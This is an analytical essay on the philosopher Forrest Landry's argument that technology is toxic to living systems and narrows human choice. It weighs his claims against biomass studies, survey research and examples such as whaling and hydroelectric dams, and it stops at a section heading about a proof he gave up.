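# Forrest Landry's critique of technology and its effect on living ecosystems

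## Who Forrest Landry is and what he values

Forrest Landry is an American philosopher, woodworker and software engineer who writes about how technology, people and the natural world affect one another. He regards technology as inherently toxic to living systems, but wants people to build less of it and use what they build to restore ecosystems, rather than abolish it. He has extended this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concluded that it would end all life on Earth. AGI is a machine system that can act competently across many domains, unlike narrow AI, which works in one, such as playing chess or reading medical scans.

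Landry works outside universities, which he says was a deliberate choice. In an undated podcast interview, Accidental Gods' *Meeting the World unmasked*, he said that a grant-giver would have wanted to shape his questions. Much of his thinking has reached the public through long conversations, in which he often mentions a proof or derivation without going through it.

### From the workshop to metaphysics

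Landry grew up in rural Maine, with woods behind the house. His father made furniture, and he saw the whole process, from standing tree to log to kitchen cabinet. Neighbours brought broken things for repair. By his early teens he had moved on from wood to metal, electronics and the mathematics behind them.

His remark that "nature doesn't negotiate" comes from this part of his life. A furniture maker can negotiate with a customer about what to build, but a board that is going to split along the grain will split regardless of what they agree. Landry means that physical and living systems have limits that don't change to suit human wishes, so people have to learn those limits and work within them. He doesn't mean that nature has a will, and he told Accidental Gods that he considers any purpose people see in nature a projection of their own. At sixteen, he vowed never to ask nature to take on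 human form for his benefit.

Landry made the vow after a long search through religious and spiritual texts. He found great depth of feeling in them, but little that connected their practices to underlying principles with anything like the clarity of engineering. So he decided to write the missing work himself. It became *An Immanent Metaphysics*, a book on the relationship between self and reality. According to Civilization Emerging's *An Immanent Metaphysics*, he wrote it before he invented the Magic-Flight Launch Box, one of the first portable vaporizers on the market. Landry founded and ran Magic Flight, the company that sold the device. An aphorism on the back of each box, "Love is that which enables choice", condenses the book.

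He also designed large software systems for the American government. *EP31 Forrest Landry on Building our Future* (2019), the listing for his first appearance on The Jim Rutt Show, mentions FBI investigative projects, the defence research agency DARPA and the congressional records system of the Library of Congress. Several other biographies repeat this list in almost the same words, which suggests one source, probably Landry himself. His third line of work is governance. He wrote *On The Nature of Human Assembly*, a paper on how small groups deliberate. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Forrest Landry*, he later collaborated with the Consilience Project, Daniel Schmachtenberger's group on governance and existential risk. Landry holds that government exists to protect the land and the people, in that order, because people without land have no future.

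### Choice, change and causation

Landry's critique of technology depends on only a small part of his metaphysics, mainly the distinction between choice, change and causation. When wind brings down a tree, one state of the world produces the next, which is causation. When a forester decides which tree to fell, that is a choice, which Landry defines as a range of possibilities, a selection among them and a consequence, according to a machine-made summary on TubeGraph. Both events change the forest, but Landry claims that the forester's selection does not reduce to causation.

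Landry's critique depends on choice being distinct from causation, because he places machines on the side of causation. If choice were merely causation, a world with more machinery and less choice would have lost nothing distinctive. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 134*, he argued that a perfectly causal universe would leave no room for values or good character. He added that science studies what people can observe and repeat, and that choosing is hard to observe or repeat. Someone watching a visitor in a gallery can see the visitor's body and eyes, but not the act of looking itself.

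Rutt objected that researchers with brain scans can already tell whether a person is looking at an X or a heart, and that people's reports of their own experience have proved fairly accurate. Landry accepted that brain states correlate with experiences, but replied that physical theory does not single out a present moment, whereas experience always has one. Rutt's examples weaken the claim that perception is hidden from science, but they leave open whether choice is a form of causation. Landry has not settled that question either. He told Rutt that the paper they were discussing did not try to prove its statements because the proofs were in other work, some of it unpublished.

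Landry also does not discuss compatibilism in the conversation. Compatibilists, who include many academic philosophers, hold that a choice can be fully caused and still be real if it comes from the chooser's own reasons. Landry's worry that technology takes away choices does not depend on his metaphysics being correct, because a person can run out of options in a deterministic world too.

Landry also says that choice has a self, rather than that a self has choices. He means that the self is what appears when choosing continues over time. This matters for ecology because the idea is not specific to humans. Landry told Rutt that the principles would hold for aliens in another universe, and he agreed when Rutt offered a nearer example, the white-tailed deer, which has no language but makes choices all day long.

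### What makes a choice good

Landry separates ethics from moral codes. A code is a set of rules for one setting, like the rules of a sport. Ethics consists of principles for choosing well in any setting. He calls his version "non-relativistic" because its principles depend on the nature of choice, not on the situation or the person. *READING*, an undated recording on his ethics, contains the two formal principles, symmetry and continuity. Symmetry requires a person who is inwardly the same to act the same way when outward circumstances differ. Continuity requires the same underlying attitude towards different things and people.

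These are demands for consistency, and on their own they do little to protect forests. A logger who cleared every valley in the same manner and frame of mind would seem to satisfy both. The ecological content comes from what Landry says about goodness itself.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 189*, he traced goodness back in steps. Goodness depends on value, value depends on meaning, and meaning depends on life and on relationships, because it arises between someone who experiences and the world that he or she experiences. In practice he counts as good whatever increases health and vitality in living systems, and as bad whatever shortens or worsens the lives of a person, a family, a community or the environment around them. (The show publishes both transcripts as rough and unrevised, so their general drift is more reliable than their exact words.)

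The first half of this is persuasive, because without living beings nothing would matter to anyone. But it does not follow that every gain in vitality is good, since a tapeworm thrives at its host's expense. Landry would probably answer with his idea of integrity, which he explains as different parts acting together as one. On this view, the health of the whole set of relationships is what counts. That helps with the tapeworm, but someone must still judge which whole to consider, and people disagree about that in most real disputes over land.

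Landry's practical test of a good choice comes from pool. A good player pockets a ball and also leaves the cue ball well placed for the next shot. A good choice likewise has a good result and keeps good choices open afterwards. A choice with a pleasant immediate result would still fail if it left someone unable ever to choose again. Landry sees being forced into worse and worse compromises as a sign that earlier choices were poor. Rutt compared the idea to what economists call optionality, and Landry accepted the comparison. He told Accidental Gods that the test also covers the future choices of everyone involved, including the person choosing.

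The pool test works best for extinction, because a lost species makes no more choices and nobody can undo the loss. Ordinary cases are harder, because the same act often opens options for one party and closes them for another. Felling an oak, for example, gives a cabinetmaker many possibilities and ends the oak's. Counting options cannot settle which matter more. Landry does ask for *good* future options, so the test depends on his account of goodness in life and relationships. He does not claim that anyone can apply the test with certainty. In his paper on ethics, he concedes that nobody can know all the consequences of even the smallest act, though Rutt complained that the concession came too near the end.

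### A price for life on Earth

Landry once tried to express the value of life in money. He told Accidental Gods that all the economic activity in the world, counting every market transaction and debt exchange, comes to roughly 350 trillion dollars a year. He put the value of the planet and everything alive on it at something like "one quadrillion quadrillion dollars", using the same economic notion of value but measuring it against the whole universe.

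The conversation then went wrong over the zeros. The host took a quadrillion to be 10¹² and multiplied the exponents to reach 10¹⁴⁴. Landry rightly said to add them, but kept the host's starting figure and arrived at 10²⁴. A quadrillion is 10¹⁵, a thousand trillion, as Landry himself had said a moment earlier. A quadrillion quadrillion is therefore 10³⁰. Yearly economic activity is 3.5 × 10¹⁴, so the ratio is

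10³⁰ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁵,

or a little over fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The slip weakened his own case. Landry said that the value of life would still be enormous if he were off by twelve orders of magnitude. That is true only with 10³⁰, which would leave a quintillion dollars, nearly 3,000 times one year of economic activity. With 10²⁴, a trillion dollars would remain, far less than the yearly figure. He also allowed for an error of two orders of magnitude in each number and put the remaining gap at eight to ten orders of magnitude, when it should be more than eleven.

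In the interview, Landry gave only the hint about the universe to explain how he reached the figure, and pointed to his TEDx talk, *The Accident of Unconsciousness*, for the reasoning. According to TubeGraph's machine-made summary, he connects the talk with how unlikely human existence is. He may therefore be arguing from scarcity, since rare things command high prices and life is, as far as anyone knows, about the rarest thing there is. This is a guess, and even if it is right, the argument needs an estimate of how rare life is and a rule for converting rarity into dollars. The interview contains neither, so it is hard to see where his confidence about two orders of magnitude comes from. In another machine-made summary, TubeGraph's *The Crucial Role of Human Choice in Addressing Global Challenges*, Landry treats it as an open question whether life is unique to Earth or abundant, and the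 answer would greatly change any price based on scarcity.

The comparison is also mismatched because the value of all life is a total, while 350 trillion dollars is a yearly flow. Do the Math's *Earth's Real Treasure* (2021) provides a fairer comparison by estimating that replacing every building, machine, vehicle and possession on Earth would cost about sixty years of world GDP, or 6 quadrillion dollars. Landry's figure is still fourteen orders of magnitude larger, so the mismatch makes little difference to his conclusion.

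The main problem is treating 10³⁰ dollars as a price. A price is an amount somebody could pay, and everything people own would cover only a tiny fraction of this one. The figure also doesn't help anyone make decisions. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, it comes to about two quadrillion dollars per square metre, more than five years of the world's economic activity. Taken literally, that would rule out building even a garden shed. Landry clearly does not want this, and in episode 189 of The Jim Rutt Show he said that some things cannot be bought and that value in his sense is wider than money.

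Do the Math makes the stronger point that no trade can bring back an extinct species, which Landry's workshop maxim also implies. Prices come from negotiation, and people can't negotiate with nature. The enormous figure is useful for telling economists that their accounts leave out almost everything that matters, but it isn't evidence that they do. The same interview contains a plainer and better argument, that if ecosystems fail, people lose the ability to grow food and the economy fails too.

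### The order of his statements

Landry's views on nature and his views on AGI support each other so neatly that it is worth knowing which he voiced first. Rutt's numbered episodes provide most of the dates. These come before the two in which Landry set out his case on AI risk, numbers 181 and 183:

- By December 2019: the TEDx talk, which the listing for episode 31 recommends to listeners.
- 16 December 2019: episode 31, on human and ecological sustainability and the collapse of civilisations. The summary on TubeGraph, apparently of this conversation, has Landry saying that industrial farming does immense damage to ecosystems, that human and natural well-being are compatible, and that technology has given people the power to destroy the world.
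- 30 November 2020: The Jim Rutt Show's *EP96 Forrest Landry on Immanent Metaphysics* (2020), on the self, choice and time.
- 4 February 2021: The Jim Rutt Show's *EP109 Forrest Landry on Immanent Metaphysics* (2021), on choice, causality and his three axioms.
- After February 2021, exact dates unknown: episode 128, more on the metaphysics, and episode 134, on ethics. In episode 134 AI comes up as an example of a subject that only AI researchers can do much about.

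One statement certainly comes after the AI-risk episodes:

- Late 2022 or 2023: episode 189, on the design of civilisations, in which Landry denies that technology is neutral and speaks of it as toxic. The transcript has no date, but Rutt refers to three years of conversations, and the first was in December 2019.

The Accidental Gods interview, in which Landry values life and proposes that machines should serve nature, is undated, as are *An Immanent Metaphysics* and the recording on ethics. The interview doesn't mention AGI, which suggests an earlier date but doesn't establish one. Searches found no text, date or venue for the TEDx talk, no transcript of episode 31, and none of the essays on Landry's website, mflb.com. Landry told Accidental Gods that he had just posted a set of questions there about the Solarpunk Manifesto, a text on futures that integrate people and nature.

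Landry's concern for ecosystems was public by the end of 2019, before the AI-risk episodes. His stronger claim, that technology is toxic by nature, is harder to date. In episode 189 he recalled that it was among the premises that led him to work on civilisation design years earlier, but he said this after he had already made his argument about AI.

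## Why he says technology displaces living things

Landry argues that technology displaces life partly because of how it handles materials and partly because living things have no defence against it. He made both arguments in a conversation about AI risk on The Jim Rutt Show. The show's *Transcript of EP 181* is another rough, unrevised text. Rutt dates the conversation to 14 March in *Transcript of EP 183*, and the year was 2023, since GPT-4 came out the same day.

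### Depletion, excess and one-way flow

Partway through, Landry stepped back from AI to make a much broader claim. Under any coherent notion of toxicity and any coherent notion of technology, he said, technology is toxic. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A living system suffers harm when it has too little of something it needs or too much of anything. A body gets sick if it loses essential minerals, and also if it takes in too much lead or chromium.
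2. Technology moves material in one direction. It takes resources from one place, builds them into itself and leaves them in another place, such as a landfill.
3. Living systems work in cycles. They reclaim atoms, and they spread flows of energy much more widely than technology does.
4. One-way movement therefore leaves too little at the source and too much at the destination, and nothing restores the balance.
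5. So technology is toxic.

Landry doesn't state the fourth step, but the argument needs it. Copper is an example of what he has in mind. Mining it removes a hillside, including the soil. The metal is used as wiring for some years and then ends up in a dump, where it can seep into the water and reach levels that the things living in it can't tolerate.

The argument is weak because its first premise is about amounts and its second is about direction. Someone who carries a flint from a riverbank to a hut has moved material one way without making anything sick. Rivers carry enormous amounts of silt one way and build fertile deltas. To get from "one-way" to "toxic", Landry needs to know how fast material leaves, how fast anything replaces it and how much the destination can absorb. On his own definition of toxicity, the argument supports the conclusion that *enough* technology is toxic. He seems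 to partly accept this, because in the same passage he recommends neither too much technology nor too little.

"Any coherent notion" is also too strong. Composting is a technology by most definitions, and its purpose is to return material to the soil. Landry could define technology as one-way processes only, but then his claim would be true by definition and wouldn't apply to composting.

### The bulldozer and the saw

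Landry's other argument is that technology overpowers living things. No animal can stop a bulldozer or a tank, he told Rutt, and no tree makes a substance that will stop a saw. Napalm can wipe out an ecosystem. In his view, nothing in the natural world can slow the spread of roads, railways, docks and buildings. He also mentioned unintended harm, such as windscreens killing insects and city lights disrupting their life cycles.

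This argument doesn't depend on waste, because clearing a forest destroys it even if every saw is recycled. It also fits losses from long before industry. According to Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, human activity contributed to the extinction of around half of all large land mammal species between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. The hunters had weapons and fire, and their prey had no effective defence against them.

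Landry overstates his case when he says that nothing in nature can slow people down. Tsetse flies, which carry a disease that kills cattle, have long kept ranchers out of much of tropical Africa. More importantly, unequal strength explains how people can harm nature, but not why they do it. Landry explains the motive with the idea of a multipolar trap, in which each party gains by taking more even though everyone loses when all of them do it.

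Whaling is an example of such a trap, and of people getting out of one. The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) estimates that marine mammals weighed about 130 million tonnes in 1850. Industrial hunting then caused this total to collapse, mainly in the mid-twentieth century. Governments began restricting the hunt in the 1960s and banned commercial hunting of great whales in 1986. Whalers were still as able to kill whales as ever, so the stronger side can hold back. But marine mammals have recovered only to about 40 million tonnes, which supports Landry's worry that such damage is hard to undo.

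### What the measurements show

In the same conversation, Landry tried to quantify displacement. He incorrectly recalled, though he was unsure of his memory, that human beings outweigh all other creatures combined. Rutt replied that domestic animals outweigh people, and Landry accepted the correction at once. Rutt was about right that wild mammals make up 5 or 6% of all mammals by weight. But he also said that the total weight of pigs is close to that of people, when it is less than a tenth as much, and he thought nematodes (tiny worms) outweigh humanity, when they weigh about a third as much.

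Landry's claim also fails if it leaves out domestic animals. Bar-On and colleagues counted only the carbon in living things so that differences in water content wouldn't distort the comparison. They estimated 0.06 billion tonnes for humans and about 2 billion for all animals, including 0.7 billion for fish. The total for animals could be wrong by a factor of five, but even the low end is more than six times the human figure. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimated the dry weight of insects, mites and other land arthropods at about 300 million tonnes, with a range of 100 to 500 million. That is similar to the figure for humans and livestock together. Humans and livestock do outweigh all other vertebrates except fish.

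Researchers have also estimated the live weight of mammals and birds, which is about six times the weight of their carbon. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains how researchers made most of these estimates, and the livestock total comes from a Weizmann Institute announcement of a 2023 census.

| Group | Live weight (million tonnes) | Method |
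|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 400 | 7.95 billion people at an average of 50 kg |
| Livestock | about 630 | United Nations head counts times regional average weights |
| Wild mammals | about 60, of which 20 on land | On land, population reports for about 6% of species and a statistical model for the rest |
| Poultry | about 30 | United Nations head counts times average weights |
| Wild birds | about 11 | Geometric mean of two estimates, 5 and 24 |

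The bird comparison is the least certain. Poultry make up about 71% of bird biomass on the central estimate, but the share could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on which figure for wild birds is right. Rutt's figure of 80% is within that range.

Researchers also disagree about the total weight of wild mammals. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, started from estimates of the total population of several hundred species. Santini and other critics used local population densities instead, and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, objected that about 85% of this weight came from ten species and that the method implied unreasonably large populations. The dispute makes little difference here, because even 55 million tonnes is only about a twentieth of the weight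 of humans and their animals.

The newest revision, which Ron Milo's group at the Weizmann Institute published in October 2025, goes back to 1850. Since then the total mass of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while the combined mass of humans and domesticated mammals has grown from about 200 million tonnes to 1,100 million.

These figures support Landry on the decline of wild mammals, but humans and their animals gained about 900 million tonnes, more than six times what wild mammals lost. Our World in Data attributes the growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and cleared land. Technology has therefore increased the total weight of living mammals. Landry would presumably reply that he values the health of whole ecosystems, and that a feedlot full of cattle doesn't replace a savanna. That's a reasonable reply, but it means that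 total animal weight can't settle the question.

Comparisons with the time before civilisation are even rougher. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that total mammal biomass has grown about fourfold since before the great extinctions, but warned that the early figures are very hard to estimate. According to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, media and campaign groups have largely ignored this uncertainty. If wild herds were once larger than the estimate assumes, people have destroyed more of them and total mammal biomass has grown less.

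Bar-On and colleagues report evidence that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began. Landry didn't mention this figure, but it is the strongest number for his case. Plants now hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, so the loss is of a similar size, and crops add back only about 10 billion tonnes. By weight, most of what has been displaced is forest. All mammals, wild and tame, hold about 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon.

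*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compares the weight of human-made objects with the dry weight of all living things. It counts solid, inanimate objects that people have made and not yet demolished or taken out of service, mostly concrete and aggregates such as gravel. The total weight of these objects overtook that of living things in about 2020, give or take six years. The Weizmann Institute's *The Mass of Human-Made Materials Now Equals the Planet's Biomass* (2020) adds that human-made mass was doubling every twenty years and would exceed two trillion tonnes by 2040 at that rate.

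Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist, told National Geographic that nobody can date the crossover precisely because there are so many ways to compute such numbers. Elhacham named plant biomass as the largest uncertainty. The comparison uses dry weight, and counting the water in living things would make the date later. The crossover shows how much people have built but not how much life they have displaced, since a road across bare desert adds as much to the total as the same road through a rainforest.

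Movement is a better measure of lost function than body weight, because ecosystems depend on animals moving around. Milo (2025) multiplies each species' total weight by the distance it travels in a year, and reports that by this measure humans move about 40 times as much as all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Movement by marine animals has at least halved since 1850. About 65% of human movement is by car or motorcycle, so this result is better evidence about technology than body weights are.

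### Whether the flow has to be one-way

The measurements show that people have displaced a great deal of life with the technology they have had so far. Landry claims that technology does this by nature, which is harder to establish.

One problem with Landry's argument is that it compares single machines with whole ecosystems. A cow also takes material from one place and leaves it in another, and the rest of the pasture, including beetles, fungi and bacteria, turns its dung back into grass. Since recycling takes a whole ecosystem, the fair comparison is with a whole industrial economy. Most economies recycle poorly because they have few equivalents of the dung beetle, but people could build more of them, and nothing in the definition of a machine rules that out. Ecosystems don't recycle everything either. Coal, for example, is what remains of plants that decomposers never finished breaking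 down.

Cheap energy explains much of the one-way flow. The geoscientist Peter Haff uses the word "technosphere" for the linked systems of machines, transport and administration that run on fossil fuels and other energy (The Tyee, 2024). For every tonne of fossil fuel it consumes, the technosphere extracts another six tonnes of sand, metal, rock, wood and stone. When fuel is cheap, digging up new material and throwing away the old often costs less than repair. Where new things are expensive, people have old ones mended, as Landry's neighbours in Maine did.

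Landry's argument about energy is stronger. Energy passes one way through both forests and technology, but a forest receives it as sunlight spread thinly over its whole area and loses it as heat, while technology concentrates power. The Weizmann Institute calculated in its 2025 release that a single large power plant of two gigawatts produces as much power as all wild land mammals use to move.

The Consilience Project, with which Landry has collaborated, is less fatalistic. It counts a change as progress only if its makers identify the side effects and deal with them as far as reasonably possible. This assumes that good design can prevent much of the harm, whereas Landry's argument, taken literally, implies that harm is inherent in technology. The two positions are closer if a lot of harm remains after makers have done what is reasonably possible. How much remains depends on how well an industrial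 economy could recycle, and no industrial economy yet recycles the way a forest does.

### Two meanings of "linear"

Rutt described GPT-style models as feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction. Landry took this as another example of technology's linearity, like its one-way flow of material, and added that many of the equations for individual artificial neurons are linear.

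This argument uses "linear" in two unrelated senses. A linear process, in Landry's sense, doesn't return material to where it came from. In a linear equation, effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes. Neither implies the other. For example, the textbook equation for a weight bobbing on a spring is linear, yet the weight moves in a perfect cycle.

Neural networks also depend on steps that aren't linear. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and then applies a nonlinear function, for example by replacing any negative total with zero. If *x* is the input and *W₁* and *W₂* are the weights of two layers, then without the nonlinear step the network computes

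*W₂*(*W₁x*) = (*W₂W₁*)*x*,

which a single layer could do just as well. A hundred layers would collapse into one in the same way, and the network could learn only very simple relationships.

Later in the conversation, Landry said that such a system is linear in itself but interacts with the world in a circular way, because it and its environment change each other. That description is better, but it no longer fits his comparison with landfill. His argument about toxicity is just as strong without the comparison.

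### Technology as part of life

In *AI Is Life*, an essay for Noema magazine, the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker rejects any division between life and technology. She doesn't mention Landry, but she develops the opposite view to his.

Walker thinks attempts to define life have failed because they look at individuals instead of lineages. She counts as "life" anything that can exist only through evolution and selection, and reserves "alive" for things in which that process is actively going on. A dead cat and a pencil are therefore life but not alive. She defines technology as the use of knowledge to make possible what would otherwise be impossible, and she includes knowledge that evolution has stored in organisms. Wings and the machinery of photosynthesis are technology by this definition, and computers and satellites belong to the same line of descent, which is about 3.8 billion years old.

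Walker's notion of technology is unusual but coherent, and much of what it covers cycles material well, which is a problem for Landry's phrase "any coherent notion of the word technology". They can still both be right about harm, because technology can come from life, as she describes, and also damage it, as he describes. A tumour, for example, descends from healthy cells and can kill the body it grew in. Walker also notes that life has sometimes failed to keep the planet in balance, causing large extinctions.

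Walker's example of photosynthesis also shows that life can poison its own surroundings. About 2.5 billion years ago, cyanobacteria released large amounts of oxygen into the air. Many microbes of the time had no protection against oxygen, so by Landry's definition it was toxic to them. But Walker points out that the oxygen later helped make multicellular life possible.

Landry's best answer would be to accept the common ancestry and argue from chemistry and speed. Oxygen was a waste product, but organisms could evolve to use it, and over hundreds of millions of years it became part of a cycle between plants and animals. Machines are different because they use other materials and energy sources. A note attached to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a lay summary of one of Landry's dialogues, makes this point by describing machines as drawing on a different "alphabet"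 of atoms. Almost nothing can feed on a discarded circuit board the way fungi and insects feed on a fallen tree. If human-made mass doubles every twenty years, organisms have no time to evolve to live on it.

This argument is stronger than the one about linearity, though it supports a weaker conclusion. If toxicity depends on what a technology is made of and how fast it accumulates, some technologies would be much less toxic than others. The wooden cabinets from his father's workshop, for instance, will eventually rot.

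## How he says technology narrows choice, and what he would change

Landry blames technology for a loss of choice, even though it gives people options they never had before. He does not deny that it gives them more power. According to the listing for his first public podcast interview, Neurohacker's *What is Ethics?* (2019), people need to choose differently now because technology keeps increasing what their choices can do. But he thinks that people's ability to choose well hasn't kept up, and that some technology weakens it.

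He made most of this argument in two conversations with Rutt on The Jim Rutt Show, *EP134 Forrest Landry on Non-Relative Ethics* (28 June 2021) and *EP 189 Forrest Landry on Civilization Design* (22 June 2023).

### Needs, wants and desires

Landry sorts motives into wants, needs and desires, according to where people can satisfy them. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2021, he said that a want is for something outside a person, such as a candy bar, which usually has to be bought. A need is met inside the person, so food does no good until someone eats it and the body gets the energy and growth it needs. A desire is met between people, in a relationship. He compared this with the meaning of the word "dog", which no single English speaker chose and which exists only because speakers share it.

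In 2023 Landry added that someone who acts from need, or from a want that an advertising agency has planted, is making a compelled choice. He traces most motives to instincts for survival, sex and company. He thinks people who don't notice these instincts are easy to steer, while those who do can work out what they desire together. He told The Jim Rutt Show that this also makes cooperation easier, because people rarely compromise over their needs, and wants for things like cars turn into contests for status.

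Phones are his main example of steering. In March 2023, he told The Jim Rutt Show that an app often carries out the intentions of its builders, who may want to show ads, sell something or influence an election. He also described people who are busy every hour of the day because they carry their phones everywhere and social media companies compete for their attention.

Landry's argument that technology narrows choice works better for wants than for needs. Hunger compelled people long before machines existed, and farming and refrigeration have freed many people from it. Landry himself observed that nobody can eat many more than six burgers a day, however rich they are. Needs can be fully met in a way that envy of the neighbours cannot. So a technology that meets needs can widen choice, even if one that creates wants narrows it.

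"Compelled" is also too strong a word for much of what advertising does. Someone who buys a tent after seeing an advert and enjoys ten years of camping has lost nothing. A better test would be whether people still stand by a choice once they understand what led them to it.

### Who controls expensive machines

Also in March 2023, Landry argued that complex technology widens the wealth gap because it takes a lot of capital to build and use. People who have the capital get most of the benefit, which lets them invest in more technology. The gap grows until everyone else can no longer organise to close it. He said that the richest tenth of one per cent were coming out ahead, and that the past fifty years stood out from almost all earlier times.

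History doesn't support the last part. Wealth in Europe was more concentrated on the eve of the First World War than it is now, and the gap narrowed during decades of rapid technical change. Wars, taxes and public services contributed a lot to that, so technology alone doesn't determine how wealth is distributed. Many inventions are also expensive to develop but cheap to use. A vaccine or a basic mobile phone gives poor people options they didn't have before.

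Landry does have a point about who controls a technology, which is different from who can use it. A person with a free social media account can post whatever the rules allow, but has little say over how the company ranks the posts or uses the data.

### Life and its representations

Landry calls physical, in-person life "embodied" and its representations "virtual". People post pictures of their holidays but not of dull afternoons at work, so their profiles look better than their lives. A company's website can also differ greatly from its premises. Rutt had suggested that the gap between the lives people have and the lives they consider good has widened since the 1950s. Landry blamed phones and social media, and said that only the internet had made such a gap possible. That can't be quite right, because the 1950s had glossy magazines and studio portraits, but phones let people look at flattering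 pictures of their neighbours throughout the day.

He also counts money as virtual. An investment affects the physical world only when somebody uses it to build or run something, so a fortune can grow on paper while the people and land it depends on do badly. For example, a farm's accounts record the harvest but not the soil, so an owner who looks only at the accounts can see good profits for years and keep ploughing while the topsoil washes away.

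Landry wants to realign the virtual with the embodied. He doesn't want to abolish representations, and doing so would be a mistake. Censuses of wild mammals are representations, and without them nobody would know how far the animals have declined. A representation becomes a problem when it is inaccurate or when the people using it never go and look at the field.

### Phones and the young

In 2021, Landry suggested that online contact was replacing something physical. When a door slams, two people in the same room hear it together and help each other settle, which they can't do on a video call. He thought this might explain why many people feel depressed or empty, but he called it an open question for research. Rutt answered that a video call with an old friend is hardly different from meeting in person, but that a call with a stranger is different.

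By 2023, Rutt and Landry were worried about young people. Rutt said that people from about ten to their early twenties had fewer friends, met less in person and had less sex. He wondered whether they would lose the taste for company, just as children who never eat vegetables don't learn to like them. Landry agreed and added that a generation without enough resilience would be less able to raise the next one.

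Survey evidence supports part of this. Twenge, Spitzberg and Campbell (2019), in *Less in-person social interaction with peers among U.S. adolescents in the 21st century and links to loneliness*, analysed surveys of 8.2 million American teenagers and new college students between 1976 and 2017. College-bound students in their last year of school spent about an hour a day less with other people in 2016 than in the late 1980s. Across the generation, time together fell as digital media use rose. But individual teenagers who used social media more also tended to see their friends more, so phone use doesn't simply replace each teenager's time with friends. Sociable teenagers may do more of both, while everyone has fewer gatherings to go to. That would fit Landry's view that the problem is cultural.

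An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and text messages. Participants spent more time seeing people in person, exercising and being in nature, and their well-being improved. However, they were mostly adults and the block was short, so the results may not show how phones affect children over the years they are growing up.

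*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) offers the best support for "compelled". College students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students kept using it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. Many were using an app they would rather nobody used. Rutt had described the same trap from a parent's perspective, using the example of a twelve-year-old whose three best friends all get smartphones for Christmas. He proposed that small communities agree to keep phones from under-16s, and Landry liked the idea.

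Phones therefore seem to replace some of the time people would spend together, and social pressure keeps people on apps they dislike. Landry's claim about the next generation is still a prediction, since people who grew up with smartphones are only now starting to have children.

### Making machines serve nature

Landry described his alternative in an episode of Accidental Gods released on 11 August 2021. He said people now assume that both nature and machines serve them, but machines mostly serve corporations, and so benefit a few people at the expense of the many. He wants people to support machines that support nature. Computers and the internet would be used to heal ecosystems, and success would mean the prosperity of the ecosystem rather than of people.

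In the same interview he said that technology had been very good for many things, and that someone in a modern suburb may live better than a medieval king. He did not want to go back to an earlier age. He also mentioned solarpunk, whose manifesto had prompted his list of questions. Longreads (2026) describes the movement's approach as learning from nature's designs to repair ecosystems and how people live together.

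Landry didn't say what his ordering would change in a particular machine, so we use a hydroelectric dam as our own example. Operators often release water when electricity prices are highest, which makes the river below rise and fall within hours. Insects that lay their eggs at the water's edge lose them when the level drops. Under Landry's ordering, the operators would first work out what the river needs, such as a spring flood, steady levels in the breeding season and a way past the dam for fish. They would generate electricity with whatever water was left.

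The cost is easy to estimate. The power from a dam is

*P* = *ηρgQH*,

where *η* is the efficiency of the turbines, *ρ* the density of water, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *Q* the flow and *H* the height of the fall. With 90% efficiency, a flow of 100 cubic metres per second and a fall of 50 metres, the dam produces about 44 megawatts. If a fifth of the water goes round the turbines for the fish, it produces about 35. Operators of Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona have tried a mild version of this. In several summers since 2018, they have kept weekend flows low and steady to protect insect eggs.

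The nine lost megawatts are a problem for Landry. If a gas plant replaces them, the river gains but another ecosystem loses, so somebody still has to decide which ecosystem to put first. And if the river would be healthiest without a dam, following his ordering seems to require demolishing the dam. Landry would say that people benefit too, because their food and much of the meaning in their lives depend on the natural world. That is true over the long run, but a town would still have to decide what to do about electricity this winter.

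His ideas on governance give the town and the people downstream a way to argue about the dam, but they don't settle the argument. In 2023 he said that the people who make a choice should match the people it affects. A choice that will affect a thousand people needs a thousand people's worth of wisdom, and one that leaves nuclear waste should take account of generations not yet born. He would have communities agree on their values first, then on a vision of the future, and only then on a plan.

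### How much technology, and for how long

Landry recommends neither too much technology nor too little, applying his definition of toxicity to technology itself. Too little would also do harm, since billions of people now depend on synthetic fertiliser, clean water systems and medicine. He sees uses for narrow AI in translation, transcription and helping doctors, but he doesn't say how to measure the right amount of technology.

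The closest Landry comes to a specific proposal is a set of conditions for a city that could last a thousand years. It must be in social, energy and ecological balance. A city without fuel or food coming in soon stops working, and one whose farms wear out their soil ends up in a dust bowl. The conditions also affect each other. For example, burning fossil fuels changes the climate, which can force people to move and cause unrest. He said the same test applies to a country or the whole planet, and that the world today mostly fails it.

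Landry called these conditions necessary and sufficient. They can't be sufficient, because a volcano can destroy even a perfectly balanced city. Whether they are necessary depends on what counts as lasting. Ancient Rome had perhaps a million people and fed many of them with grain from Egypt and North Africa. When those supplies failed, its population fell to a small fraction of that, but the city survived. Landry noted that cities outlast companies partly because of their location on the land and near water. A good harbour can keep a city going through centuries of poor balance. The test makes more sense for the planet, which can't import grain from elsewhere.

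### The proof he gave up

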